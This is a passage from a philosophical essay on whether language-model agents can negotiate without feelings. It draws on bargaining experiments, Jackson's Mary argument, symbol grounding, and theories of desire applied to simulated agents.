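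Van Kleef had two rival predictions. Anger might be contagious, so that sellers with an angry buyer would become angry themselves and concede less. Or sellers might treat the anger as information about how far the buyer would go, and concede more to save the deal. The students conceded more to the angry buyer than to the happy one. The second experiment confirmed that people were using the emotion to estimate the other side's limit. The effect disappeared when the other side made large concessions, presumably because these showed that the buyer could concede more, even if the notes sounded annoyed.

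Nobody in these experiments was angry. The anger that led the sellers to concede existed only as text, which is what the sceptic says about emotions in a simulated company. But it worked because the sellers believed a real person felt it. The researchers had even told them that the buyer didn't know the notes would be passed on, which made a bluff seem unlikely. If the sellers had known that any buyer could produce angry notes at will, they would have had less reason to concede.

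Anger is evidence of a limit only if it tends to appear when the limit is close. In the budget case, engineering wrote that its team would be furious with half a budget. If engineering would write this as readily about an offer of $60,000 as about one of $51,000, marketing can learn nothing from it about engineering's limit. Marketing would learn just as little from the anger of a human head of engineering who complained about everything.

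### Threats, promises and guilt

In *Passions within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank argued that feelings can benefit people because they override self-interest. In one example, Jones owns a $200 briefcase that Smith would like to steal. Going to court would cost Jones $300 in lost earnings, so a purely self-interested Jones would let the theft go, and Smith, knowing this, would take the briefcase. If Smith knows instead that Jones would be too angry to let it go, he leaves the briefcase alone and Jones doesn't lose the $300. Guilt can make promises credible in a similar way. A person who would feel terrible about cheating is a safer business partner, and so gets offers that a known cynic doesn't.

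The argument only works if other people can recognise the feeling and if it is hard to fake, since otherwise everyone in Jones's position would pretend to be hot-tempered. Frank pointed to signs such as blushing, tone of voice and facial expression, which most people control badly. Proposers in the ultimatum game seem to take likely refusals into account, since Civai and colleagues note that they are much less fair in the dictator game, where the other player has to accept whatever the proposer gives.

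Guilt matters most where no threat is available. In the trust game, one player hands money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to send back. Nothing compels the second player to return any. Schneider and Koenigs report that patients with ventromedial damage repay less than others do, and that they also share less in the dictator game. Krajbich, Adolphs and colleagues (2009), in *Economic Games Quantify Diminished Sense of Guilt in Patients*, analysed such choices with a formal model that subtracts something from a payoff when the shares are unequal. In its simplest form, such a model gives an outcome this value:

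own payoff − *a* × (how much more the other gets) − *b* × (how much more one gets oneself)

The weight *a* stands for envy or resentment, and *b* for guilt. If a responder is offered $2 out of $10, accepting is worth 2 − 6*a*, because the proposer would get $6 more, and refusing is worth 0. The responder therefore refuses if *a* is greater than one third. In the dictator game, keeping all $10 is worth 10 − 10*b* and an even split is worth 5, so a player prefers the even split if *b* is greater than one half.

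A low *b* describes the patients' choices well, but *b* is estimated from how much money they gave away. The researchers call whatever makes *b* positive "guilt", but a programmer could give simple software the same weight. The games also involved anonymous strangers. Colleagues who will negotiate again over next year's budget have other reasons to behave decently, some of them selfish, that a single anonymous payment can't measure.

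### Negotiating for somebody else

Bargaining doesn't have to come from the negotiator's own feelings about the stake, and much professional negotiation doesn't. A lawyer on a fixed fee who dislikes her client can still turn down $40,000 for an injury and accept $55,000, because of what the client needs and what a court would probably award. The volunteers who played for the next participant were in a similar position, and they were just as ready to refuse as when the money was their own.

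A diplomat may have written instructions to defend a fishing quota that he privately thinks is far too high. His offers then conflict with his feelings about the quota. He refuses a quota of 40,000 tonnes and accepts one of 45,000 because his instructions set that limit, as a document did for the agent in Schelling's house purchase. The sceptic can say that he still has a felt motivation, such as wanting to keep his job. That explains why he follows his instructions but not where his limit is, because he would follow different instructions with the same anxiety about his career.

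Students in a classroom exercise have no client or government, and the Amsterdam students had no real phones to trade. They took part for course credit or ten guilders, and only those who reached a deal received lottery tickets for their points, with a prize of about $40. Psychologists still treat such exercises as negotiations, and much of what they know about emotion in bargaining comes from them. A sceptic who relies on this research to show that feelings matter can't also say that people who divide up imaginary goods are only pretending to negotiate.

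Lawyers, diplomats and students show that people can negotiate without having feelings about what is at stake. But they all feel something, if only boredom or a wish to do well, so these cases leave open whether something with no feelings could negotiate.

### Firms as negotiators

A firm is the most familiar candidate for a negotiator without feelings. It signs contracts and bargains with unions, and it can bargain in bad faith, but few people think that General Electric feels anything. A firm's aims can even differ from those of everyone in it. If three directors would pay at most $12,000, $16,000 and $23,000 for a house and they agree to use the average, the firm's limit is $17,000, which differs from each director's own limit.

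The philosopher Kendy Hess has argued that some firms are agents in their own right, with commitments that guide their members' work whether or not the members share them. In *Corporate Crocodile Tears?* (2017), Gunnar Björnsson and Hess extended this to guilt and indignation, arguing that a firm can have states that play the part these attitudes play in a person, even if the firm doesn't feel them. Suppose a company breaks a promise to a supplier, admits it, pays compensation and changes its rules so that it won't happen again. On a view like theirs, this can be the company's own response to having done wrong, rather than just a show put on by its managers.

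The sceptic has a good reply: a firm isn't conscious, but its members are, and perhaps it can act only because they are. Semler (2025) acknowledges this in *Moral Agency without Consciousness* and therefore sets firms aside. Semler instead imagines a team that has to build a robot that can act for moral reasons and be responsible for what it does, but cannot make it conscious. Semler argues that the team could succeed in principle. The robot would need to be able to act, have moral concepts, respond to moral reasons and understand morality, and none of these abilities requires consciousness.

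Only the argument about action bears on bargaining. On the standard philosophical account, something acts intentionally if beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour in the right way. Someone who packs a passport for Zurich believes that Switzerland is a country, but holding that belief doesn't feel like anything. In another of Semler's examples, Thea wants a marker to write on a whiteboard, but she needn't feel any longing for it. Semler allows that a chain of such wants might end in some feeling of fulfilment, but doubts that this feeling is part of wanting the marker.

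Thea is conscious, though, and so is everyone else in these examples. A sceptic may suspect that her unfelt want for a marker counts as a want only because it serves something she cares about in the felt sense. Semler replies that Thea's further aim, sharing what she knows, doesn't seem to come with a particular feeling either. That is plausible, but it doesn't fully answer the suspicion, because Thea is still a person who can feel. Semler also avoids saying that existing AI systems have the abilities in question.

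Bargaining requires less than moral agency does. Semler gives toddlers as an example of agents who lack moral concepts, yet toddlers bargain over bedtime. So if Semler is right that moral agency doesn't require feelings, an agent without feelings should be able to negotiate too. Even if a robot could not be morally responsible without consciousness, it might still be able to hold out for a better price.

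### Who stands behind the two department heads

The sceptic's reply about firms applies to human bargaining in general. The negotiator may be indifferent and the principal may be a legal fiction, but somebody further along the chain will always be glad or sorry about the result.

In the budget case, it's hard to say whose feelings would make this a negotiation. The firm's employees are imaginary. The people whose writing trained the model had feelings when they wrote, but they gain nothing from how this $100,000 is split. The best candidate is the researcher, who may care a great deal about the experiment but wrote the prompts for both sides and presumably doesn't mind whether marketing gets $43,000 or $49,000. Similarly, if one person owned both companies in a lawsuit and didn't care which won, that person's feelings could hardly make the lawyers' talks a negotiation.

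If negotiation requires a feeling person with something to gain, the two heads are not negotiating. This is probably the sceptic's best argument about the imaginary firm, but it has little to do with whether language models feel, since the same two agents would meet the requirement if they were dividing a real company's budget.

Requiring real stakes also has an odd consequence. Suppose that before the talks the researcher decides whether two real departments will get the money the agents agree on, and seals the decision in an envelope that nobody opens until the talks are over. On the sceptic's view, the agents negotiated only if the decision was yes, although their messages would have been the same either way. It seems more natural to say that they did the same thing in both cases, and that it had consequences in one of them. Experimental economists often pay people for one round drawn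 at random, and nobody thinks the participants bargained only in the round that was drawn. The sceptic can answer that every round had some chance of counting, and that a chance is already a stake. That is a fair reply, since a purely imaginary budget doesn't offer even a chance.

### Which jobs something unfelt could do

The angry buyer in Amsterdam was a program, so software has already signalled a limit without feeling anything. Its success depended on people believing that a human was writing, so it doesn't show that they would give way to anger they knew came from a machine. They might if they had found that the machine's complaints reliably came before a refusal.

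Software can also make a threat credible. Civai and colleagues describe an experiment by Winter and Zamir (2005) in which proposers in the ultimatum game faced virtual responders. Some responders were far more tolerant of unfair offers than people are, and others were far less tolerant. The proposers quickly learned to make fair offers to the less tolerant responders and unfair offers to the rest. A rule that always refuses $2 protects its owner as Jones's temper protects the briefcase, and perhaps does so better, because a temper can cool. A language-model agent is less dependable than a fixed rule, so its threats are only as credible as its record of carrying them out. Its promises are harder to make credible, because it must also be clear who has to put things right if the agent breaks one.

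Outcomes can have value without feelings if "value" means only that they affect a choice. A limit in a prompt can give them this kind of value, provided that the agent's offers change appropriately when the limit does. The promised €2 had no such value for the patients who refused it. But a number in a prompt can't make the spring launch matter to anybody. That requires someone, though not necessarily the negotiator, to care whether the launch goes ahead.

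Of the things feelings do in bargaining, sustaining a relationship would be the hardest to do fully without them. An agent with a record of past dealings and a positive *b* could return favours and refuse to deal with cheats, and between two agents that might be enough. But people want more from each other than fair exchange. If a human head of engineering learned that marketing's apology for a broken promise came from a rule about unequal payoffs, she might accept the compensation and still think nobody had apologised to her.

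## Knowing about bargaining without having experienced it

Premise 2 of the sceptic's argument starts with the claim that language models know about bargaining only from text. A model's training data contain more salary disputes than any human negotiator could read about, but the model has never had its own pay at stake. It is natural to think that it must be missing something important. Philosophers have argued for more than forty years about a similar case, in which a scientist knows everything about colour except what it looks like.

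### Mary and the colour red

In *Epiphenomenal Qualia*, Frank Jackson (1982) imagined Mary, a brilliant scientist who has to study the world from a black-and-white room through a black-and-white television. She specialises in vision and learns every physical fact about what happens when people look at ripe tomatoes or the sky, including which wavelengths reach the eye and how the nervous system then causes someone to say "The sky is blue". Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something when she left the room and saw colours for the first time.

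If she does, her earlier knowledge was incomplete even though she had all the physical information, so some information about the world isn't physical. Jackson therefore rejected physicalism, which he defined as the view that all correct information is physical information. He used "physical" broadly, to include the functional role of a mental state, meaning its causes and effects. He thought physical information leaves out the felt quality of experiences, which philosophers call qualia. His examples include the hurtfulness of pain and "pangs of jealousy", so the argument should also cover the fear of losing a job.

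A sceptic about bargaining agents might welcome this argument, but probably not the rest of Jackson's paper, which defends the possibility that qualia have no effect on the physical world. People seem to avoid pain because it hurts, but one event in the brain might produce both the hurt and the avoidance. Jackson compared this to a Western in which a fist crosses the screen and a head then jerks back. The first image seems to cause the second, but the film and projector produce both. If that is right about qualia, the felt quality of fear has never made anyone lower a price, and premise 1 is false even of people. A sceptic who uses the argument about Mary therefore has to reject this account of causes to keep premise 1.

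### What Mary gains

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Qualia* describes the argument as one of the most discussed objections to physicalism. In most replies, philosophers accept that Mary changes when she sees red but deny that she learns a non-physical fact.

Laurence Nemirow and David Lewis argued that when Mary first sees red, she gains the abilities to recognise, remember and imagine it. Someone who has attended every lecture on cycling still can't ride a bicycle, but nobody concludes that cycling involves non-physical facts. Earl Conee objected that a person can have the ability to imagine a colour without knowing what it looks like. In his example, Martha can picture any shade that lies between two shades she has seen. Cherry red is such a shade, but she has never seen or pictured it, so she doesn't yet know what it looks like. Conee proposed instead that Mary gains acquaintance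 with red, a direct familiarity that comes only from experiencing it. On this view, she could have known every fact about red in advance, much as someone can know every fact about Lisbon without having been there.

Other physicalists say Mary learns an old fact in a new way. A clerk may know that the finance director is on leave without knowing that the woman he met in the lift is on leave, although they are the same person. Similarly, Mary already knew the brain state involved in seeing red by its scientific description, and now she can also think of it as the state she is in. Critics ask why the way the state appears to her isn't a further fact she had missed.

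Jackson eventually gave up his conclusion. In *Postscript on Qualia*, he reasons that Mary's new knowledge has purely physical causes, and that people shouldn't hold opinions that go beyond what the best explanation of those opinions requires. To explain why she still seems to learn something more, he suggests that experience is an unusually quick way of getting complicated information. Finding out whether the weather in Chicago is typical for the time of year requires collecting and comparing many facts. Seeing red delivers equally complicated information all at once, so the information seems to be about something simple and non-physical.

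He also points out that nobody needs to have seen red to know what it is like, since a false memory of seeing it would be enough. So even if a model has never felt anything, it doesn't automatically follow that it can't know what feeling is like.

L. A. Paul applied a related idea to decisions in *Transformative Experience* (2014). Paul argues that people without children can't know what having a child would be like for them, and that the experience may also change what they care about. They therefore can't choose rationally just by comparing how the two lives would feel. Negotiators face the same difficulty when the thing at stake is unlike anything they have experienced. Yet couples negotiate about whether to have a child, and people negotiate the terms of jobs unlike any they have held. If Paul is right, they are still bargaining, though without important knowledge about what they are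 bargaining over.

### A bargainer who has never wanted anything

Jackson's paper doesn't discuss bargaining, so this parallel is invented. Ruth has read everything written about bargaining, including every handbook, every transcript and every study that scanned people's brains as they refused a low offer. She has never wanted or feared anything. She now sits down to bargain with a man who is asking $9,000 for a used van and needs the money for rent.

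Ruth may lack three different things:

- knowledge of what wanting is like
- the skill of bargaining
- wants of her own

Mary's case bears directly only on knowledge of what wanting is like. If Jackson's original intuition is right, Ruth can't learn from reading what it is like to dread the first of the month. This could well handicap her, because she might misjudge how far the seller will come down. But human negotiators manage with similar gaps. A childless lawyer can negotiate custody for a client even though, on Paul's view, she can't know what having a child of her own would be like.

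Skill at bargaining is different from the abilities Lewis and Nemirow described, which are abilities to imagine and recognise an experience. A skilled bargainer can tell when a seller is bluffing and knows when to stop talking. Someone who has read all the handbooks may still panic when the seller names a price and waits. Practice usually fixes this, and researchers can measure skill by the deals a negotiator gets. Language models produce counter-offers fluently, but in some experiments agents have worked out what the other side cared about most and then made poor use of it. That would make them bad negotiators, but it wouldn't show that they aren't negotiating.

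Ruth's lack of wants is a much more serious problem. She doesn't care whether she gets the van or what she pays for it, so $9,000 and $90,000 are the same to her. She has no limit, and she doesn't rank the possible deals, which was one of the conditions for negotiating. She could say "I really can't go above seven", as the handbooks recommend, but she would lose nothing by paying $8,000. The sceptic is right that Ruth, as described, would only be producing text that looks like negotiation. It is hard to see why she would even have opened the books. Mary doesn't have this problem, because Jackson deprived her only of colour, and she presumably wanted to finish her research.

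So the sceptic needs to show that the agents have no wants, and can't do this by arguing about what they know. A former smoker may remember exactly what craving a cigarette is like without wanting one. A newborn wants milk without having learned anything about hunger. If a surgeon gave Ruth a false memory of longing for a van, she would know what longing is like and still have no reason to refuse $90,000. Jackson distinguished knowing about an experience from having it in his example of Fred, who sorts ripe tomatoes into two piles because he sees two colours where everyone else sees one red. He wrote that other people might learn what Fred's extra colour is like, but that no amount of knowledge about Fred would put them in Fred's position.

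One sceptical argument depends on the unproven premise that language models don't know what wanting is like. It concludes that they have never had felt wants, since anyone who has had them knows what wanting is like. The fact that models learned from text doesn't show that they lack this knowledge, and the usual reason for believing they lack it is that they feel nothing, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

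Suppose a friend now asks Ruth to buy the van for at most $8,000. Her offers might start to depend on that figure, and she might walk away at $8,500. Her reading can't settle whether she would then want something or only act as though she did, because that depends on what wanting is.

### The dictionary and the octopus

Ruth and Mary understand what they read, but some critics of language models deny that the models do. If a model doesn't understand what "$43,000" or "developer" means, it can't offer either, whether or not it wants anything. This would support the sceptic's conclusion without any premise about feelings.

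Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, asks the reader to imagine learning Chinese from a dictionary that defines Chinese words in Chinese. Each definition leads only to more unknown characters. This would be difficult for someone who already spoke another language, though people have deciphered ancient scripts in a similar way, using what they knew about the world. Harnad thinks it would be impossible for someone learning a first language, even with all of Chinese literature to read, because that too consists of symbols. His argument develops John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man follows rules for answering Chinese messages without understanding them.

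His solution was to connect some words to the senses. A child learns to pick out horses and stripes by seeing them. A child who is then told that a zebra is a horse with stripes can recognise one without having seen it before. "Zebra" gets its connection to the world through the simpler words. Much of the vocabulary of bargaining seems to work the same way. Anyone who understands "worst", "deal" and "accept" can learn from a single sentence that a limit is the worst deal a negotiator would accept. The remaining difficulty is explaining how a system that has only received text could understand the simpler words.

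*The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that Harnad's criticism was aimed at symbolic AI, meaning programs that manipulate symbols by explicit rules, while Searle's also covers neural networks. Harnad even suggested using a neural network to link names to things in his own system, but it was to learn from sensory input such as the shapes of horses. A network that learned only from text would still seem to connect words only to other words. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) repeats Harnad's diagnosis that text is ungrounded.

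Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, made the same kind of argument about language models. They define meaning as a relation between expressions and the communicative intents people use them to convey, so understanding an expression means working out the intent behind it. They argue that a system trained only on expressions has nothing to learn this relation from.

"Climbing towards NLU" (Bender and Koller, 2020) describes a thought experiment in which two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English but learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus, which has never seen a coconut or a rope, repeats something B often said,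 "Cool idea, great job!" A is satisfied, but only because she supplies the meaning herself. Later, a bear chases A, who asks how to make a weapon from some sticks, and the octopus has nothing useful to say.

Bender and Koller tried the bear message on GPT-2, a model from 2019, which answered, "You're not going to get away with this!" Current models give sensible advice about bears, but that doesn't refute the argument, which applies to systems trained only to predict text. Bender and Koller accepted that a system might learn some meaning if it was also trained on photographs, records of whether a conversation succeeded, or even code accompanied by tests of its output. Many current models learn from images as well as text, and reinforcement learning rewards them for answers that pass a check. The octopus is therefore a poor analogy for them, though it is hard to say how much meaning they get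 from these extra sources.

The objection is also weaker in a simulated company than on an island. Bender and Koller allow communicative intents to be about abstract things such as bank accounts and computer files. In the budget case, "$43,000" refers to an entry in a record, and when the agents agree, the software changes that entry. An agent that can read the record, propose a change and see the result is connected to what it is talking about in a way the octopus never was to coconuts. It has no such connection to the spring launch, which doesn't exist in this company.

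The octopus is an awkward example for the sceptic, who objects that the agents have no felt wants. The octopus does not grasp meaning, but it does have a felt want: it cuts the cable because it feels lonely. If A and B had been haggling over coconuts, the octopus could have asked for eight and come down to six. But it wanted company, so it would have done best to keep A talking and never settle, like an employer who bargains only on the surface.

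### Colour without sight

People blind from birth are in a real version of Mary's situation, though they know far less physics, and experiments have tested what they know about colour. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle, and that they can reason about what causes things to have their colours. They must have learned this mostly from what other people say.

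Blind people can pick up even subtle associations with colour. Sighted people tend to judge red heavier than yellow, an association nobody deliberately teaches. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people who had been blind from an early age made the same judgement, though less strongly.

Knowledge gained without direct experience can also have gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment in which most blind participants could accurately name the colours of fruit and vegetables, but they didn't use colour when asked to sort the same foods into groups. In another experiment, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than bears, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows.

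These results count against the idea that a person must experience something to know much about it. They are weaker evidence about language models, because blind people lack only one sense, and nobody can test a person who learned every word from text. Blind people have felt the heat of a fire and the weight of a melon, so Harnad could say that their colour words are connected to the world through words for things they can touch. They have also wanted and feared things all their lives.

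### Which parts of human concepts models recover

Language models come closer to that condition. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) compared models' concepts with people's for about 4,400 English words. They took existing ratings by several thousand people and gave two OpenAI models and two Google models nearly the same instructions those people had received. The ratings covered general qualities, such as how exciting a word is or whether it stands for something good or bad. They also covered how much people experience a thing through a particular sense, or through actions with a part of the body such as the foot.

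The models did well at rating how good or bad words are. GPT-4's ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with the human averages, where 1 would mean that both ranked the words identically. A stricter test was whether a model's ratings resembled one person's as closely as another person's did, with each model compared on each quality separately. The models showed no sign of falling short in 16 of 28 comparisons on the general qualities, but in only 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on bodily action. GPT-4 accounted for all six of the sensory and bodily cases. In both model families, the model also trained on images was closer to people on qualities related to vision.

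For bargaining, the pattern is mixed. How good or bad an outcome is matters far more in a negotiation than how people use their feet. But the sensory questions included interoception, the sense of what is happening inside one's own body, which is closely linked to emotion. Three of the four models fell short of the human standard on interoception.

The researchers also had to reword the question. When they asked how much the model experienced a word through its senses, it kept answering that it had no body, so they asked how much human beings do. The ratings therefore measure what models know about human experience, and they would be the same whether or not the models had any experience of their own.

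These models date from 2023 and early 2024. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) tested 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on abstract words such as "justice". In one experiment, they asked each model for four properties or situations that came to mind for each of 293 nouns. They sorted the answers into four kinds: the senses and movement, emotions and inner states, social life, and verbal association. They then compared the mix for each word with the mix in people's answers.

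No model correlated with people above about 0.37, whereas two groups of people would correlate at about 0.97. The models gave many more verbal associations than people did and far fewer emotions and inner states. Larger models were no better, and the models resembled each other more than they resembled people. A second experiment with different words gave nearly the same result.

The models did much better when the researchers asked about emotion directly. In a rating task covering 14 qualities, including emotion and morality, the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.89 for people, and larger models did score higher on this task. Chlapanis and colleagues also found patterns of activity inside two smaller Google models that tracked such qualities. When they strengthened the pattern for inner states, inner states came up more often in the model's responses. The models therefore contain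 much of the relevant information, but it doesn't come up in their responses as it does in people's. Similarly, the blind participants named a fruit's colour correctly but then ignored it when sorting.

Listing associations for single words is very different from dividing a budget, so these experiments can't show how an agent would behave in a negotiation, but they do suggest a weakness to look for. If a researcher asked the agent playing engineering how people feel about redundancy, it would probably answer well. But when marketing proposes to take another $5,000, the agent might be less likely than a human head of engineering to think of the team's fear of redundancy unprompted.

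## Whether an agent can want something without feeling it

Philosophers disagree about what wanting is. Their disagreement bears equally on Ruth, once she has her friend's limit of $8,000, and on a head of engineering whose limit is a line in a prompt.

### Four accounts of desire

A person who wants something usually acts, feels and thinks in characteristic ways. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), for example, Nora wants tea. She will typically make herself a cup, enjoy the thought of it, dislike being without it and keep thinking about it. Philosophers disagree about which of these makes her state a desire and which merely tend to accompany it. Schroeder (2006), in *Desire*, names action, pleasure and reward-based learning as the three main candidates.

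The most widely held theory explains wanting in terms of action. The philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe wrote that "the primitive sign of wanting is trying to get." Defenders of the theory say that to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. Nora wants tea if she would go to the cupboard when she thinks there is tea in it, and to the shop when she thinks the cupboard is empty. The theory includes belief because a simpler version, which equates wanting something with being disposed to act so as to bring it about, would imply that a woman who tends to stutter wants to stutter.

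A language model may tend to write "I can't go below $50,000" whenever a conversation about budgets reaches a certain point. That tendency alone is no more a desire than the stutter is. On the improved theory, it would be a desire if the agent also did other things that it believed would probably get it the money.

A sceptic about bargaining agents would probably prefer the theory based on pleasure, which says that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when one seems to have it and displeasure when one seems not to. This separates wanting to go to a parents' meeting from merely judging that one ought to go. Either can get a person there, but only someone who wants to go looks forward to it. But the tea seems to please Nora because she wanted it. *Pleasure and Desire*, a post on a philosophy of mind blog, reports that most philosophers explain pleasure by desire, as an experience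 that one wants to have or to continue. If they are right, explaining desire by pleasure is circular.

Schroeder's own theory starts from the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine. He argues that this system is the common cause of the actions and pleasures that go with desire, and that its output is an unconscious form of learning. On this theory, a creature wants tea if it uses representations of tea to drive that learning. Rats deprived of their reward systems still seem to enjoy tastes, which suggests that the system causes pleasure but is not identical to it. The theory also implies that an organism could want sunny days without enjoying them, missing them or being moved to do anything about them, which many people find hard to accept.

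On Daniel Dennett's account, a system has certain beliefs and goals if an observer can predict its behaviour well by treating it as a rational agent that has them. The account doesn't require any particular internal state. According to Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini in *AI Wellbeing*, Dennett answers the worry that this gives desires to thermometers by requiring that the attribution explain the system better than treating it as a physical object or an artefact would. A thermometer is easy enough to explain as a column of expanding liquid.

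### Weather Watchers and Vulcans

In *Mental Reality* (1994), Galen Strawson imagined Weather Watchers, creatures that are rooted to the ground, can't do anything and have no disposition to try. But they have sensations, thoughts and feelings, and they care about the weather, so they hope for sunshine and are disappointed by cloud. Strawson concluded that they have desires, which would mean that desire isn't a disposition to act. He thought some people with neurological injuries might be in a similar condition.

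Defenders of the action theory can reply that a Weather Watcher only wishes for sunshine, as someone in despair may wish never to have been born. This reply is a little strained, because a farmer can't produce rain either and plainly wants it. But the farmer, unlike the Weather Watcher, would act if there were anything to do. On Dennett's account, the Weather Watchers also have no desires, since they have no behaviour to predict. On Schroeder's theory, they could want sunshine if thinking of it drove the right kind of learning.

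David Chalmers described the opposite case in *Reality+* (2022). His Vulcans, a more extreme version of the ones in *Star Trek*, are conscious and can see, hear and think, but they never feel pleasure, pain or emotion. Chalmers supposed that they could still have serious goals, such as advancing science or helping the people around them. The pleasure theory implies that a Vulcan who spends forty years looking for a proof has never wanted to find it, which is about as hard to believe as the claim that the Weather Watchers want nothing.

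One way to respect both intuitions is to say that "wanting" covers both caring, in a felt way, how things turn out and steering towards an outcome, which normally go together in people. Bargaining depends on the steering. A Weather Watcher may long for the sun, but it can't bargain because it can't make or refuse an offer. A Vulcan with a limit of $8,000 could haggle over the van without any felt concern for the result.

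The Vulcans are a good objection to tying desire to pleasure, but not to tying it to consciousness, because Vulcans are conscious and a felt motivation doesn't have to be pleasant or unpleasant. A Vulcan might consciously experience a theorem as worth proving. A being with a Vulcan's goals but no consciousness is a harder case, and people's intuitions about it are much less firm. If the sceptic is right that models feel nothing, a language-model agent is at best a being of this kind.

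### What the head of engineering wants

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini quote Robert Stalnaker's version of the action theory, on which wanting something means being disposed to act in ways that would tend to bring it about if one's beliefs were true. So whether engineering wants its $50,000 depends on what it would do in other versions of the talks. If its prompt also mentioned that the finance director keeps a reserve for urgent repairs, and marketing refused to compromise, an agent that wanted the money would ask about the reserve. Only repeating the demand in new words would be closer to a verbal habit than a desire.

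The engineering agent may also want less than it appears to. Its prompt sets a floor of $50,000 and includes nothing about a furious team. If the agent says its team will be furious but settles for exactly $50,000 whenever marketing pushes, its behaviour is evidence that it wants a deal at or above the floor, but not that it wants to spare anyone's feelings.

Dennett's account leads to a similar test, in which two observers predict when the engineering agent will refuse. One knows the agent's limit and treats the agent as trying to protect it. The other knows only how conversations about budgets usually go. If the first observer's predictions are much better, then the agent wants to protect its limit in Dennett's sense.

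On the pleasure theory, whether the agent wants anything depends on its ability to be pleased by $57,000 or displeased by $43,000, and nobody knows if it can be. To use this theory to show that the agents want nothing, the sceptic would first have to show that they feel nothing.

Schroeder's theory is less favourable to the agent, even though it doesn't mention feelings. Developers used rewards to change the model's weights in training, but the weights stay fixed during the talks, so the next run starts the same way whether engineering gets $57,000 or $50,000. This makes it hard to see how engineering could want the money on this theory. The model may have met the conditions during training, though even that is doubtful, because software outside the model usually calculates the reward. But if a drug stopped all reward-based learning in Nora for an afternoon and she went on making tea, most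 people would say that she still wanted the tea. Schroeder could answer that she still has the machinery for such learning, which a model running on fixed weights lacks.

### Goals written in a file

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini applied these theories to language-model agents. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town that Park and colleagues built in 2023. Each resident had a growing file of memories and a written backstory that gave their occupation, relationships and goals. The software fed the important memories to GPT-3.5, an old OpenAI model, which planned the resident's next day.

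One resident's backstory included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. The agent met everyone in the town, invited them, asked what activities they would like and used their answers in its plans. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that the sentence stating the goal functioned as a desire. The agent could revise its plans as the day went on, and without the goal, little would connect its many conversations or explain why a party gradually took shape.

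They conclude that such agents have desires on Dennett's account and on every plausible version of the action theory that leaves out feelings. The main exception they find is the pleasure theory, on which the agents have no desires if they can't be conscious. They also discuss Eric Schwitzgebel's view that believing something is partly a matter of being disposed to have certain conscious experiences. On that view, an agent that behaves and reasons appropriately but feels nothing is a borderline believer. A similar view of desire would make engineering a borderline case of wanting, and perhaps of bargaining too.

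The budget example fits their argument fairly well, since engineering's limit is also a sentence that the software feeds to a model. The researcher put it there, but an employee's aims often come from someone else too. The case that a model can want something without such software is weaker. Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, examined models' internal representations and dispositions to act, and found that the evidence did not settle whether models have beliefs, desires and intentions.

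Asking whether something is an agent may be too crude a question anyway. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, rates systems on five scales:

- goal-directedness, or seeking certain states in many different situations
- autonomy, or acting without someone else's prompting and learning from experience
- efficacy, or affecting the world without help
- planning over long periods
- intentionality, or acting for reasons

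Even bacteria are goal-directed to a small degree, because they reliably avoid harmful substances, but a pocket calculator isn't, because it has no state that it keeps seeking. Dung reserves a higher degree for systems that represent how good an outcome is separately from which actions lead to it, and use both to choose what to do. Other systems act from something like habit, having learned only that a certain action tends to bring good results. If the engineering agent says "I can't do that" because those words usually come before a better offer, it is acting from habit. If it weighs the value of a developer's week against what marketing would offer in exchange, it is closer to Dung's higher degree of goal-directedness.

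Engineering would score unevenly on the other scales. It has little autonomy, because it acts only when the software prompts it. It has more efficacy than a plain chatbot, since its agreement changes a record, but the record belongs to an imaginary firm. Dung proposes that an agent has intentionality if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or reject them, and leaves open whether less would be enough. Dung also assumes that acting for reasons doesn't require consciousness, and acknowledges that this is controversial. A sceptic who thinks that acting for a reason requires feeling something can therefore reject that assumption and still accept most of Dung's framework.

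Chalmers has proposed a vocabulary that avoids the dispute. A system has a "quasi-desire" for something if an observer can interpret its behaviour as that of a system that desires it. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, points out that philosophers like Dennett define desire this way. Chalmers uses the definition only for a new word, so nobody has to agree that a quasi-desire is a real desire. Congdon gives the example of Claude, Anthropic's model, which seems to quasi-desire to send appreciative emails to famous computer scientists.

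The idea also helps explain how the same model can write both sides of the budget talks, and so seem to want engineering to get both more money and less. Chalmers argues in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* that the quasi-agents people talk to are virtual entities tied to a particular thread of conversation and its memory, rather than models or pieces of hardware. Engineering and marketing have separate prompts and histories, so on this view they are two quasi-agents with opposed quasi-desires, and neither wants both outcomes.

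All this evidence comes from the agents' behaviour and software. Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should interpret a system's internal mechanisms, as well as its behaviour, in terms of attitudes such as belief and desire. A sceptic has good reason to ask for this, because a model trained on human text could produce the right sentences in many situations. It would help to know whether the model also has functional motives, meaning internal states that steer its choices as a want or an emotion would, whether or not anyone feels them.

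### Emotion concepts inside Claude

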